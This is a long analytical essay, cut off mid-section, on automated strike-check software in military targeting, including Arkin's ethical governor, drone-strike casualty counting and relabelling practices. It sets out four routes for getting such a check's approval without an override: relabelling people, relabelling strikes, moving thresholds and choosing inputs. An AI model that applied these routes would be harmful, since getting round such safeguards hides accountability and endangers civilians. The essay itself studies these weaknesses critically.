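# How Operators Can Defeat Automated Strike Checks by Redefining Targets and Inputs

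## What an automated strike check decides, and how it can be defeated without an override

An automated strike check is software that tests a proposed attack against rules and can approve or refuse it. The rules come from the law of war and from the force's rules of engagement, which are its own orders on when it may fire. Rules of engagement are often stricter than the law. The check acts as a machine veto if its refusal blocks the attack unless an authorised person overrides it.

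In an invented case, a targeting cell asks to bomb a house. Its analysts have identified one man inside as an enemy commander, and drone video shows four other people there, including two men who helped him unload a truck that morning. The software counts the four as civilians and forecasts that all of them will die. The force's limit for a target of this rank is two civilian deaths, so the software rejects the request. An hour later the cell resubmits it and the software approves it, although the same five people are in the house and the cell has learned nothing new about any of them. Somebody has changed the entry for the two men from "civilian" to "fighter" because they helped unload the truck. The forecast of civilian deaths is now two, which is within the limit.

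An authorised officer could have read the refusal, decided to attack anyway and signed for it. That would have been an override, which is an open decision to attack despite the check's refusal, normally recorded against a named person. The cell used circumvention instead, which means getting the check's approval by changing its definitions, thresholds, scope or inputs when the facts on the ground have not changed. The difference matters most afterwards, because an override leaves an investigator a refusal, a name and usually a reason, while circumvention leaves an approval that looks much like the approval of any strike that met the rules. In this case, the record lists the two men as dead fighters.

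The term applies regardless of motive. Whoever relabelled the men may have sincerely thought that unloading the truck made them fighters, and may even have been legally right. The term would not apply if a second drone pass had shown both men carrying rifles and their labels had been corrected to match, because the check depends on users to make such corrections.

### The questions a check asks

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) is the fullest public account of what a strike check must cover, though it was written for people. The instruction, which a classified version has since replaced, lists five questions that staff must answer before engaging any target. Have we identified the target? Are there civilians or protected objects within reach of the weapon? Could another weapon or method spare them? If not, how many casualties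 do we expect? Would that number be excessive, or does a higher commander need to decide?

The first of these depends on a legal question, whether the force may attack the target at all. The rule of distinction requires attackers to tell civilians and civilian objects apart from combatants and military objectives, and to attack only the latter. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) counts it among the rules that apply to any use of AI in war. For a person, the answer depends on combatant status, the label that determines whether someone may be attacked or must be counted as a civilian at risk. The Joint Chiefs define a civilian as someone outside the military who is "not taking a direct part in hostilities", so the label depends heavily on what counts as "direct". Their instruction also excludes incidental harm to people who would be lawful targets from collateral damage and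 calls it "additional damage" instead. Moving one person from civilian to fighter therefore adds a lawful target and removes a casualty from the collateral damage forecast.

Positive identification is the recognition of a target from observed characteristics such as appearance, electronic signals or biometric data. The instruction lets each combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region or function, set its own requirements for positive identification. In software, the requirement would become a confidence threshold, the minimum certainty or score at which a person or object counts as an identified target. According to a footnote in the instruction, most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets.

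The collateral damage estimate is a pre-strike forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. Analysts draw a circle around the target, with a radius based on weapons data, and look for anything civilian inside it. If they find nothing, the estimate is "low" and the work stops. If they find something, they repeat the analysis with more specific assumptions about the weapon and its fuze, through up to five levels. At the fifth, they estimate casualties using tables of how many people each type of building holds by day and by night. They then apply a factor that counts either all of those people or a quarter of them as likely casualties. The method leaves out people whose presence nobody can reasonably predict, such as pedestrians and people in passing cars. The Joint Chiefs warn commanders not to treat the resulting numbers as "ground truth".

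Expected civilian harm is subject to a legal rule and an administrative limit. The legal rule, proportionality, is set out in the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. It forbids an attack whose expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated", but gives no numerical threshold. The administrative limit, a civilian casualty limit, is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a force refuses a strike or sends it to a higher commander. US doctrine called this the non-combatant casualty cut-off value. Under the 2015 instruction, targets with estimates above it went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless the rules of engagement had delegated the decision. Because the limit is policy, a strike can be disproportionate below it or lawful above it.

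The Pentagon dropped the cut-off value from its doctrine in 2018, and a spokesman told Defense Daily, a trade newspaper, that the department had not found it "effective or useful". People can work without a fixed number because they can argue about each case, but software that has to return a yes or a no needs a threshold, whether someone enters it as a number or builds it into a formula.

The five official questions leave out an earlier one: whether the strike needs checking at all. The Joint Chiefs require no formal estimate for tank cannon, or for direct-fire aircraft weapons of 105 millimetres or less, and they state that the method does not limit a commander's right of self-defence. Wes Bryant, who directed American air strikes as an Air Force sergeant, writes in the Lieber Institute's *U.S. Strike Cells* (2022) that every strike must meet the same criteria: an identified target, rules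 of engagement that permit the attack, and civilian risks that the team has found and reduced. But approvals for a deliberate strike can take hours, days or weeks. A self-defence strike, one justified by an imminent threat to one's own or allied forces, exists to avoid that delay. Bryant defends the arrangement because soldiers under fire cannot wait for approvals, but it also means that how a strike is labelled determines how many people review it beforehand.

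### Four routes around a refusal

The answer to each of these questions comes from outside the check, so whoever controls that answer can change the result. There are four main ways to do this, and the cell in the invented case could have used any of them.

- Relabel the people: the cell counts the two helpers as fighters, so that they drop out of the forecast.
- Relabel the strike or the place: the cell describes the attack as self-defence, or the house as a command post, so that looser rules apply.
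- Move the threshold: a commander raises the limit from two deaths to four, or accepts a weaker identification than before.
- Choose the inputs: the cell gives the software an older image or a lower occupancy figure, in which fewer people appear.

None of this involves hacking. The code correctly applies its rules to the information it is given, so testing the software alone would not reveal the problem.

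### What forces use today

No armed force has publicly confirmed using an automated system that can veto a human decision to fire. Armed forces do have software that proposes targets, software that forecasts civilian harm, and people who are supposed to review the results.

The best-documented targeting software is the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the 2026 war with Iran. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, by the think tank CSIS, computer-vision models mark possible targets on drone or satellite video. A user selects one and compares the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it by time to strike, distance and fuel. An algorithm can rank those options, and the user then orders the strike. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* adds that the system can draw up target lists and rank them by strategic importance.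 Such a ranking could easily feed a military necessity score, a rating of a target's importance used to set how much civilian harm a force will tolerate. Neither account describes a step at which the software rejects a strike.

The software's makers are working to shorten the process between approving a target and striking it. Rozouvan reports in *Palantir streamlining software and personnel role towards automated targeting* that Palantir, the company behind Maven, told the defence publisher Janes in May 2026 that parts of its platform can be automated up to the point where a person approves a target and the software connects sensor to weapon. In one example, the platform sent a message to an aircraft's fire-control computer, and the pilot only had to confirm by releasing the missile. A person still makes the decision, but fewer other people are involved who might object.

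Software for estimating civilian harm is older and closer in form to a strike check. The Pentagon used a program called DCiDE and later folded it into a more automated tool, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine. The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence* notes that some states have computerised the estimate, and that commanders use it as one source of information among several. The accuracy of these forecasts is disputed. The Pentagon told Defense Daily that it was generally not practical to produce statistics on how well such a tool reduces civilian casualties. Larry Lewis, who had worked on a 2010 study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, replied that it was both practical and necessary, because predicted and actual harm differ. Lewis's argument is the stronger one when the software can veto a strike. An experienced commander can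 discount an estimate whose error rate is unknown, but a veto based on that estimate would block some lawful strikes and allow some unlawful ones even if every user were honest.

Law and policy place the final judgement with people. The ICRC holds that humans must determine whether an attack is lawful, and that a computer's output may inform that decision but not replace it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) reviews six US Senate bills on military AI and finds that most of them treat human judgement as the primary safeguard. The provisions it describes let a person supervise, question or shut down the machine, but none would give the machine power to stop a person from acting.

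Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not guarantee control over AI-enabled decisions, according to Oliverio (2026) in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*. A machine veto is one possible response, but there is little public information about existing protections. In November, Hathaway, Pushkin and Strawn (2026), in *Questions for Congress*, were still proposing questions for legislators to ask the Defense Department about its use of AI for targeting and its protections against civilian harm.

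### What human procedures can tell us about a machine

Most of the evidence about circumvention therefore comes from human procedures, in which an officer, analyst or lawyer can refuse a strike. A smaller part comes from partly automated targeting, in which software supplies a label or forecast and people act on it. Published designs, such as the roboticist Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor", describe how a full software veto would work, but nobody has publicly reported how one performs when commanders badly want a strike.

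The record of human analysts is still relevant to automated checks, because software would do the same step with the same information. The American estimate is already close to an algorithm. It goes through fixed levels, uses values from tables and ends by comparing two numbers, and the Joint Chiefs say that staff can do it with or without an automated tool. The analyst confirms that somebody else has identified the target, and then calculates. Software doing the analyst's job would rely on that same identification, along with the casualty limit from the rules of engagement and the imagery in the file, which could be almost 90 days old before the analyst had to warn the commander about it. If a careful human misses a wrong label, there is little reason to expect a program that receives only the label to catch it.

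The inference is weaker in other respects. Reported cases become public through leaks, lawsuits and investigations, mostly after civilians have died, so they can show that a way around a check exists, but not how often forces use it. A lawyer who sees the same request twice in an hour can also ask what changed, which a program may be unable to do. But lawyers can be tired, outranked or eager to help, and software has none of these problems. A well-built check could log every edit to a label and lock the limits against local changes, which would make some workarounds harder than they are now. Whether a machine would be easier or harder to get around than a person probably depends on design details like these.

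A machine veto would also change officers' incentives. In the 2015 procedure, a missing identification stopped the process, but a high casualty forecast did not. The Joint Chiefs said the method should not be the "sole justification to impede or delay fires on a legal military target". An officer facing a high forecast could refer it up the chain of command, or weigh it against other considerations and go ahead with the proper authority. Under a machine veto, the same forecast would block the strike until somebody signed an override, and an officer who did not want to sign would have a new reason to try to lower the forecast instead.

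## The ethical governor: what a machine veto takes on trust

How an officer could lower a forecast depends on where the software gets its figures. The most detailed public design for a machine veto is Ronald Arkin's ethical governor, which he described with Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. The US Army Research Office funded the work. *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (Arkin, 2009), the project's final report, describes the aim as an artificial "conscience" for an armed robot, with limits taken from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. In the project's online survey, 59% of respondents thought an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, though the typical respondent was a young man who already liked robots.

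The governor is a prototype that its designers tested on an imaginary drone in MissionLab, a simulator for robot missions. It screens shots proposed by a robot's own control software, whereas people proposed the attack in the invented case of the house. But people still write the governor's rules and supply much of its data, and circumvention works by manipulating those rules and data.

### From a proposed shot to a permission or a refusal

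The governor sits between the software that steers the robot and the hardware that fires. Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, call it a "bolt-on component" and compare it to the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within safe limits. They require every lethal response to fall outside the set of unethical lethal responses. If a proposed response falls inside that set, the governor replaces it with no action or with an alternative that passes.

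The process starts when the control software proposes to fire. In the simulations it proposed to fire at every enemy target it identified, so any restraint had to come from the governor. Somebody must already have authorised lethal force, military necessity must exist, and somebody must have assumed responsibility.

An evidence generator then turns sensor data, mission details and outside intelligence into true-or-false statements, such as "the target is inside a kill zone" (an area where the mission allows attacks) or "the target is near a medical facility". The software works these out again each time the robot proposes an action.

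The governor first requires a statement that the system is certain enough of what the target is. It then tests the prohibitions, each a logical formula, and blocks the shot if any of them is true. The formula that protects cultural property, for example, is true whenever the robot has identified a target that is close to a cultural landmark.

If no prohibition applies, the governor checks that at least one obligation from the mission's rules of engagement is true. This makes it stricter than a list of forbidden targets, because it permits a strike only if somebody has already told it to attack targets of that type. *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* (Arkin, Wagner and Duncan, 2009) defends the requirement partly because it helps establish who is responsible for a killing.

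The software checks proportionality last, by searching through weapons and release positions. It starts with the most effective weapon for the target and tries every release position from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards positions that would breach a prohibition, for instance because the blast would reach a hospital. For the rest, it estimates casualties and damage to buildings, and keeps the position with the least harm. If that harm is still too great for a target of this importance, it switches to a less effective weapon and searches again.

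If the search succeeds, a gate called the lethality permitter lets the weapon fire. If the search runs out of weapons, or an earlier test fails, the gate stays shut. When a constraint blocks the shot, the governor reports which one, so that the robot or its commander can make a new plan. This report helps an honest commander, who can wait for the convoy to leave the hospital, but is just as useful to somebody who wants to know which entry to change.

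### What comes from outside

The governor calculates very little about the world for itself. It needs all of the following from somewhere else:

- The class of each person or object, such as combatant or noncombatant, which comes from the robot's perception system.
- The certainty of that classification, written λ. Outside intelligence can update it, by a method that the designers left open.
- The confidence threshold, written τ. People set it before the operation, and it can differ between missions and between classes of target.
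- Maps and intelligence, including the edges of kill zones, the positions of protected sites and reports from the military's data network.
- The military necessity score, from 1 to 5. The proportionality search starts from this score and has no means of testing it.
- An active flag on each constraint. If the flag is off, the governor skips the constraint.
- Weapon data, such as how likely each weapon is to destroy a given type of target and how far its effects reach.

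The designers gave the legal rules the strongest protection. Constraints that encode the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, and changing them takes "two-key" permission from two authorised people. Constraints for a particular mission sit in a short-term memory. Arkin and colleagues describe a lighter safeguard for the obligations among them, in which the operator reads each one and ticks a box to accept it. This would make it hard for the operator to claim later not to have known what the robot was there to attack, but it does little to restrain an operator and a commander who both want the strike. The threshold and the necessity score are also mission settings, and the two-key rule does not cover them.

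Arkin's *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* cites survey figures that suggest this gap matters. In a 2006 report from the US Army Surgeon General's office on soldiers and marines deployed to Iraq, just under 10% said their unit modified the rules of engagement to accomplish the mission, and 17% agreed with treating all noncombatants as insurgents. Arkin uses these findings to argue that robots could behave better than soldiers. The staff who set a governor's thresholds and labels might hold different views from the troops surveyed, but they would belong to the same armed forces and want the same missions to succeed.

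### Changing the answer while the target stays the same

The proportionality search depends on a small table that sets how much collateral damage each level of necessity allows. The designers call its values hypothetical, so the table illustrates the mechanism but doesn't indicate what limits an army would choose.

| Necessity score | Most collateral damage the governor will accept |
|---|---|
| 1 | None |
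| 2 | Low |
| 3 or 4 | Medium |
| 5 | High |

Suppose a drone finds an enemy truck with a necessity score of 2, and the least harmful way of destroying it would still cause medium damage. The strike is forbidden. It becomes permissible if somebody raises the score to 3 or relabels enough of the bystanders as combatants for the damage estimate to fall to low, even though the truck and the people around it are the same.

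A planner can have an honest reason to raise the score. New intelligence might show that the truck carries the radar for an air-defence battery, and then the planner ought to raise the score. But the software receives the same number 3 whether or not the reason is honest.

At a score of 5, the table permits every level of damage, so anyone who can enter a 5 can remove the damage limit and leave only the prohibitions. A higher score can also lead to a bigger weapon, because the search starts with the most effective one and stops as soon as the damage is acceptable. In the prototype's made-up data, a 500-pound GBU-12 bomb is 90% effective against a small convoy and can harm noncombatants within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile is 20% effective and can harm them within 20 feet. A high score would let the search stop at the bomb, while a low score might make it continue to the missile.

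In the same data, a person's label can also determine whether he counts as a casualty, which the designers probably did not intend. As a sensible precaution, each weapon has a wider damage radius for noncombatants than for combatants. For the Hellfire, the radii are 20 feet and 10 feet. A man standing 15 feet from the impact therefore counts as a casualty if he is labelled "noncombatant" and as unharmed if he is labelled "combatant".

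The certainty threshold works in a similar way. Suppose the perception system classes a target as a combatant with λ = 0.70. If the mission threshold is τ = 0.80, the governor blocks the shot. If somebody lowers the threshold to τ = 0.65, the same target passes. If the scores are well calibrated, a classification at 0.70 is wrong three times in ten. The 0.80 threshold allows an error rate of at most one in five, and the 0.65 threshold allows slightly more than one in three.

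The design includes a legitimate way to overcome this kind of refusal. Arkin and colleagues suggest that a robot below the threshold could use tactics that increase its certainty, which might mean circling for a better view. If the second look raised λ to 0.85, the target would pass at the original threshold because of new information. Lowering τ to 0.65 gets the same approval without any new information about the target.

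Switching off a constraint is different, because the design can treat it as an override. The active flag lets planners fit the stored rules to a mission, but it also marks the constraints that an operator has overridden. Overriding a prohibition during a mission requires two authorised people and sends a notice to higher authorities. Raising a necessity score from 2 to 3 can also lead to the weapon firing, but it is part of setting the mission up. The distinction is less clear before take-off, when turning off one of the mission's own rules could be mistaken for ordinary planning.

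Even without an override, a wrong label, a low threshold or an inflated necessity score would make the governor approve a shot that it should have refused. It therefore doesn't follow that a system with no override could "only err on the side of not firing", which is the reason Arkin and colleagues give, in their paper on responsibility, for suggesting that it may be wise to leave the override out. Removing the override would leave these other routes open and close the only one that leaves a signature.

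### The cemetery and the convoy

One of the simulated missions re-enacts a US military decision not to bomb a group of Taliban at a funeral, which the Associated Press reported in September 2006. In the simulation, a drone finds a gathering of enemy soldiers in a cemetery, inside a kill zone, and the control software proposes to attack. The evidence generator records that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition on attacking cultural property applies. The governor blocks the shot, and the commander learns why.

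This works only because the data mark the cemetery as a landmark. If somebody deletes the marking, or loads a map that never had it, the evidence generator has no basis for the statement and the formula comes out false. The governor then checks the obligations and finds an instruction to attack such gatherings. When it estimates collateral damage, the mourners are not counted as civilians because the system has already classed them as enemy soldiers, though a real funeral would probably include relatives and neighbours. None of this changes the rule about cultural property, so it doesn't require the two keys that protect that rule.

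A second mission puts an enemy convoy near a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a stationary taxi. The necessity score is 2. The search rejects every release position that would damage the hospital, because damaging it is prohibited. It also rejects positions that would damage the apartment building, but only because the collateral damage would be too great for a target of this importance. It eventually finds a position for the GBU-12 that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi.

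The hospital and the apartment building fare equally well, but the hospital is better protected. If the convoy's necessity score were 5, the rule about hospitals would still apply. The software would still choose a position that spared the apartments if it could find one, but otherwise the table would allow it to bomb them. The hospital is safe as long as it is on the map, but the safety of the apartment residents depends on the necessity score that someone enters for the convoy.

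### Recognising a combatant

The ethical governor depends on a system that identifies targets correctly. Arkin and colleagues assume that accurate target discrimination, with a measure of its uncertainty, will become possible despite the confusion of battle, but they concede that it is "currently beyond the state-of-the-art in most situations".

Arkin expects robots to outdo soldiers eventually, for several reasons. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold fire in uncertain cases. It can carry better sensors and combine information from more sources faster. It can also be built without fear, anger, or the human habit of fitting new information to an expected story. He thinks that habit contributed to the US warship Vincennes shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Even so, he lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" that remain.

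The main criticism is that the governor depends heavily on this assumption. Sharkey (2012), in *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, calls the governor a "back-end system" that relies entirely on information from other systems that nobody has built yet. He doubts that better sensors would be enough, because programmers have no definition of a civilian they could turn into code. The 1949 Geneva Convention requires common sense, and the 1977 protocol defines a civilian as anyone who is not a combatant.

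In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) adds that recognising a rifle does not show that its carrier is a combatant, since in many conflict zones men carry weapons as a matter of honour. To estimate civilian harm, a system must also find and count the unarmed people nearby, including children. Sparrow accepts that these problems would be smaller in narrowly restricted settings, but he thinks autonomous weapons are unlikely to be used ethically against insurgents, or against infantry in cities, for the foreseeable future.

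Software such as the Maven Smart System now marks possible targets on drone video, so part of the front end that Sharkey found missing exists. His point about definitions has held up better. Even with perfect video of the two men unloading the truck, people could disagree about whether that made them fighters. A person has to choose the label, or choose the rule that assigns it. As machine vision improves, the governor's output will depend more on that choice.

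Proportionality has a similar gap. Sharkey separates the easy problem of choosing the weapon and aim that do least harm from the hard problem of deciding whether the attack is worth the harm at all. In his example, the right software might reduce the number of children killed in a strike near a school from 200 to 50 by choosing a different bomb, but somebody must still decide whether to strike. The governor's search handles the easy problem, but for the hard one it looks up an answer that people gave in advance when they wrote the table and scored the target.

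Another objection, from the philosopher Andreas Matthias, comes closest to describing circumvention. Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, argues that the comparison with Watt's steam engine governor is misleading because it hides a clash of interests. An engine's owner wants it to run at a safe speed, but a commander may badly want a strike that the ethical governor is meant to refuse. Matthias concludes that this clash makes effective control impossible in the form that Arkin proposes.

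He expanded on this in a German magazine interview with Reisener and Lehr, *Wir müssten schon über ein alternatives Universum reden* (2012). He said that the military writes the rules of engagement the machine would enforce, and that it has no interest in impartial rules that might occasionally favour the enemy. He also thought the rules were too inconsistent to serve as binding instructions. As an example, he cited rules for Kosovo that protected civilian objects but, as he read them, made every aircraft in enemy airspace a legitimate target.

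The governor can handle the Kosovo example because it tests prohibitions before obligations, so an airliner would be safe as long as the system had labelled it as civilian. The conflict of interest is harder to dismiss. "Impossible" may be too strong, since someone with no stake in the strike could control the threshold, the necessity score and the map. But the 2009 design leaves the mission settings to the people running the mission. Having independent outsiders build the moral software, as Matthias wanted, would not by itself solve the problem if a commander could still enter the necessity score.

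### Other designs for a machine veto

Arkin and Ulam also designed a veto that takes effect after a strike goes wrong. Their "ethical adaptor", also from 2009, compares the harm a strike caused with the harm the governor forecast. If the difference exceeds a set limit, the software adds points to a running total that the designers call guilt, though they stress that the robot feels nothing. As the total rises, the software disables the robot's weapons, starting with the most destructive. At the maximum, it disables all of them until people have reviewed the mission, unless an operator overrides the lock.

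Arkin and colleagues calculate the points for each strike as a(β − θ), where β is a weighted sum of the harm, θ is a threshold that people set at the start of the mission, and a is a scaling factor between 0 and 1. In one simulation, a drone dropped a bomb after forecasting no civilian harm, but ground forces then reported two dead noncombatants. The adaptor raised the total, using a = 0.75 for a mission of moderate necessity. The designers chose the values arbitrarily and present the system as a proof of concept.

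A lock of this kind could catch some false inputs, because an understated forecast would show up as excess harm. But important missions get a lower value of a. If β − θ were 40, an a of 0.75 would add 30 points and an a of 0.25 only 10. Overstating necessity would therefore weaken the penalty after a strike as well as the limit before it. The adaptor also depends on an honest count of the dead. If the ground forces had reported the two noncombatants as fighters, the noncombatant toll would have left them out.

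*Keeping Autonomous Weapons Ethical* (2018), in Issues in Science and Technology, describes an analyst's later proposal that separate, fast-acting "AI Guardians" should oversee autonomous weapons, as a minimum condition for using them. The proposal had no working system behind it. A guardian could improve on the governor's check if it had its own sources, such as an independent map of protected sites or a separate feed from the drone. If it read the same mission file as the governor, with the same labels and the same necessity score, it would have no more basis for vetoing a strike.

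## Relabelling people as combatants

In another invented case, an enemy commander is staying in a house with 13 other people: six adult men, four women and three children. The software classes all 13 as civilians and forecasts that the planned bomb will kill everyone inside. The limit is ten civilian deaths, so the software rejects the strike. Somebody then relabels the six men as fighters because they are adult men living with an enemy commander. The forecast of civilian deaths drops to seven and the software approves the strike, although the bomb will still kill the same 14 people.

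Relabelling three of the men would have been enough, since a forecast of ten is within the limit. A cell that wanted the strike could relabel the three who looked most suspicious and leave the other labels unchanged, which a reviewer might take as a sign of care.

Labelling a man as a combatant removes him from the forecast of civilian deaths and also makes him someone the force may attack in his own right. If one of the six drives away before the bomb falls, the cell can ask to hit his car, and the forecast of civilian deaths will be zero if he is alone. Raising the limit to 13 would also have got the first strike approved, but it would have left a record of 13 expected civilian deaths and would not have exposed anyone to a second attack.

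Almost all reported cases of relabelling people as combatants come from human procedures. The main exception is Lavender, a partly automated Israeli system whose definition of an operative changed.

### The presumption of civilian status

Article 50 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Software that followed this rule would label a man "civilian" by default if the file held no evidence about him, and anyone who wanted a different label would have to enter a reason. If the default were "combatant", nobody would need to relabel the six men in the house, because the software would already have left them out of the forecast.

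The protocol does not define how much doubt is enough. When Britain ratified it, the government stated that it understood the rule to apply only when substantial doubt remains after a commander has assessed the available information. A programmer would have to turn "substantial" into a confidence threshold, and the protocol does not specify one.

The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, first issued in 2015, held that customary law contained no presumption of civilian status. In July 2023 the Pentagon rewrote that passage to tell commanders to presume that people were protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicated that they were military objectives.

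That moved the American starting point close to article 50. The two texts may still differ when information conflicts about whether a man is a fighter. Article 50 requires that he be considered a civilian if there is doubt, while a commander could read the manual as permitting an attack once enough of the information suggests that he is a fighter.

### Military-age males

The best-known report of the opposite default concerns American drone strikes. Becker and Shane's 2012 New York Times article, *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, reported that President Obama had accepted a disputed CIA method for counting civilian casualties. Several officials said the method in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Airwars, a group that tracks civilian harm, wrote that the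 method was understood to date from the Bush administration.

Counterterrorism officials defended the method as simple logic, arguing that people in an area of known terrorist activity, or with a senior al-Qaeda operative, were probably up to no good. One official argued that al-Qaeda was secretive and suspicious, so innocent neighbours would not be riding to the border in its trucks full of weapons. Others in the government objected strongly enough to take their concerns to the White House. One called the method "guilt by association" and complained, "They count the corpses and they're not really sure who they are."

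Later accounts often treat this as a single rule about whom the United States could kill. There are really three rules that could use sex and age in this way, and a force could adopt any one of them without the others:

- A targeting rule determines whom the force may attack.
- An estimate rule determines whom analysts count as civilians when they forecast the harm from a strike.
- A counting rule determines how analysts classify the dead.

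Only the targeting and estimate rules can directly change whether a check approves a strike. The method that Becker and Shane describe is a counting rule, because it relies on posthumous proof of innocence, which can only come after the strike. MERIP's *Anatomy of the US Targeted Killing Policy* (2012) shows how easily people confuse counting rules with targeting rules. It quotes the Times passage as a description of signature strikes, which are a way of choosing targets.

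### Signature strikes

A signature strike is an attack on unidentified people whose behaviour matches a pattern associated with fighters. In a "personality strike", by contrast, the force knows the name of the person it wants to kill. The Intercept, drawing on Steve Coll's reporting in the New Yorker, describes 2008 rules for signature strikes that were based partly on sex and age. They permitted attacks on unidentified armed men of fighting age who were engaged in or associated with suspicious activity.

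On paper, a man of fighting age became a target only if he was also armed and connected to something suspicious. How much these conditions protected people depended on what the CIA found suspicious, and Becker and Shane report that some State Department officials thought its criteria were too lax. A joke in the government was that the agency would see "three guys doing jumping jacks" and conclude that it had found a training camp. Sceptics also pointed out that men loading fertiliser onto a truck might be bomb-makers or farmers.

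A rule like this would be easy to automate. Computer vision could plausibly identify people as adult, male and armed, and the software would then compare the group's activity with a list of signatures. But men loading a truck with fertiliser look the same on video whether they are bombmakers or farmers, so the result would depend on whether somebody had put "loading fertiliser" on the list.

Obama at first refused to allow signature strikes in Yemen. His national security adviser, General James Jones, set out the policy in a memo that he called a "governor, if you will, on the throttle". Within two years the Defense Department could attack suspects in Yemen whose names it did not know. Officials called these attacks Terrorist Attack Disruption Strikes and said that the criteria were tighter than for signature strikes, because they required evidence of a threat to the United States. The details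 were secret, so outsiders could not tell how much the two kinds of strike differed beyond their names.

### Counting the dead

The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the Obama administration's own totals in *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). The summary covers 473 strikes outside Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria between January 2009 and the end of 2015. It gives between 2,372 and 2,581 combatant deaths and between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths, which would make non-combatants between 2% and 5% of the dead. Non-governmental organisations' estimates of non-combatant deaths ranged from just over 200 to slightly more than 900.

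A footnote, apparently written in response to the Times, states that men of military age may be non-combatants and that the government does not consider every such man near a target a combatant. The main text goes further and includes people whose status analysts could not establish in the non-combatant range, the default that article 50 would suggest. The *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) repeats the footnote.

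This does not show that Becker and Shane were wrong. The method they described allowed for exceptions, so it is compatible with a statement that not all men are deemed combatants. ODNI also notes that review procedures had evolved, and the practice could have changed between 2012 and 2016. But if analysts had counted every doubtful death as a non-combatant since 2009, the totals look surprisingly low. Savage, in *Q&A with the Pentagon about Battle Damage Assessments*, points out that two strikes would account for roughly all of the lower figure. One in Yemen in December 2009 reportedly killed 41 Bedouins camped beside an al-Qaeda base, and another in Pakistan in March 2011 killed between 26 and 48 people, most of them apparently villagers discussing a mining dispute.

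ODNI explains the gap with outside counts by saying that the government had intelligence other organisations lacked, that it could identify some of the dead as members of armed groups from the work they did for those groups, and that terrorist organisations spread false reports. These explanations may be true of particular strikes. The later summary for 2016 found no discrepancies with credible outside reporting on non-combatant deaths, so the gap was not inevitable. The public evidence is still strongest for a counting rule that, at least around 2012, heavily favoured classifying the dead as combatants.

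### Whether forecasts left men out too

There is less evidence that the CIA applied such a rule to estimates made before a strike. Becker and Shane report that Obama wanted to decide personally on any strike for which the CIA lacked "near certainty" of zero civilian deaths. They add that the directive changed the programme little, partly because of how the agency counted casualties. This is plausible, because an officer who knows that every man in a compound will be counted as a militant can be nearly certain that bombing it will kill no civilians. But none of the officials quoted describes analysts leaving men out of an estimate of civilian deaths before a strike.

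A case from August 2009 shows that forecasts did sometimes count people near a target as innocent. The CIA had found Baitullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, with his wife at her parents' home. CIA director Leon Panetta warned the White House that a strike would not meet the near-certainty standard. Obama approved it anyway, and the strike killed Mehsud, his wife and, by some accounts, other relatives. This report classes that as an override, because the CIA gave its forecast and the president accepted the deaths. The case is weaker evidence of how forecasts counted men, since a forecast that excluded every adult male would still have included Mehsud's wife.

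The Pentagon described a stricter practice for the military's own strikes. Savage had wondered whether the official totals left out the Bedouins in Yemen because they sold food to the fighters next door. The Pentagon answered that its analysts would include such people in the forecast before a strike. Afterwards, the analysts would count them as non-combatants, even if they were inside the camp and knew that it might be attacked, unless they belonged to the armed group or took a direct part in the fighting. Savage concluded that his theory appeared to be wrong.

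By that standard, the six men in the house would stay in the forecast unless someone had evidence of what they did for the commander. But the answers describe Defense Department rules, and the 2012 complaints were about the CIA.

### What sex and age can show

The defence of the counting rule relied on where people were and whom they were with. In the invented house, the four women live at the same address with the same commander as the six men. Only sex separates the women from the men, and only age separates the men from any boys among the children. If living with a commander is good evidence that someone is a fighter, the rule should count the women too; otherwise, it is classifying the men by sex and age alone.

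Being an adult man can be weak evidence that someone is a fighter. Suppose a district has 1,000 people, of whom 20 are fighters, all adult men. A quarter of the other 980 (245) are also adult men. A randomly chosen resident has a 2% chance of being a fighter, while a randomly chosen adult man has a chance of 20 in 265, or about 7.5%. A check that labelled every adult man a fighter would therefore be wrong about more than nine in ten of them. The chance would be higher for a man in a commander's house, perhaps much higher, but a force would need evidence of how much higher before it could justify a confidence threshold.

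The same shortcut can distort records that outsiders keep. The Intercept recounts Coll's interview with Noor Behram, a photojournalist who spent years documenting strike sites in North Waziristan, Pakistan. Behram had learned from editors and other journalists that people would take a dead fruit seller for a militant if he had long hair and a beard, so he decided to focus on children. This made his photographs harder to dismiss, but a record built this way would show relatively little about adult men, whose status is most often in dispute.

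### Two Israeli counts

The war in Gaza allows a rare comparison between two counts from the same army, one based on commanders' reports and the other on names. +972 Magazine's *Israeli army database suggests at least 83% of Gaza dead were civilians*, an investigation with Local Call and the Guardian, describes a classified Israeli military intelligence database that lists 47,653 people whom the army considered active in the military wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. By May 2025, it listed about 8,900 of them as killed, 7,330 with certainty and the rest as probable. A source familiar with the database said each certain death was linked to a specific piece of intelligence.

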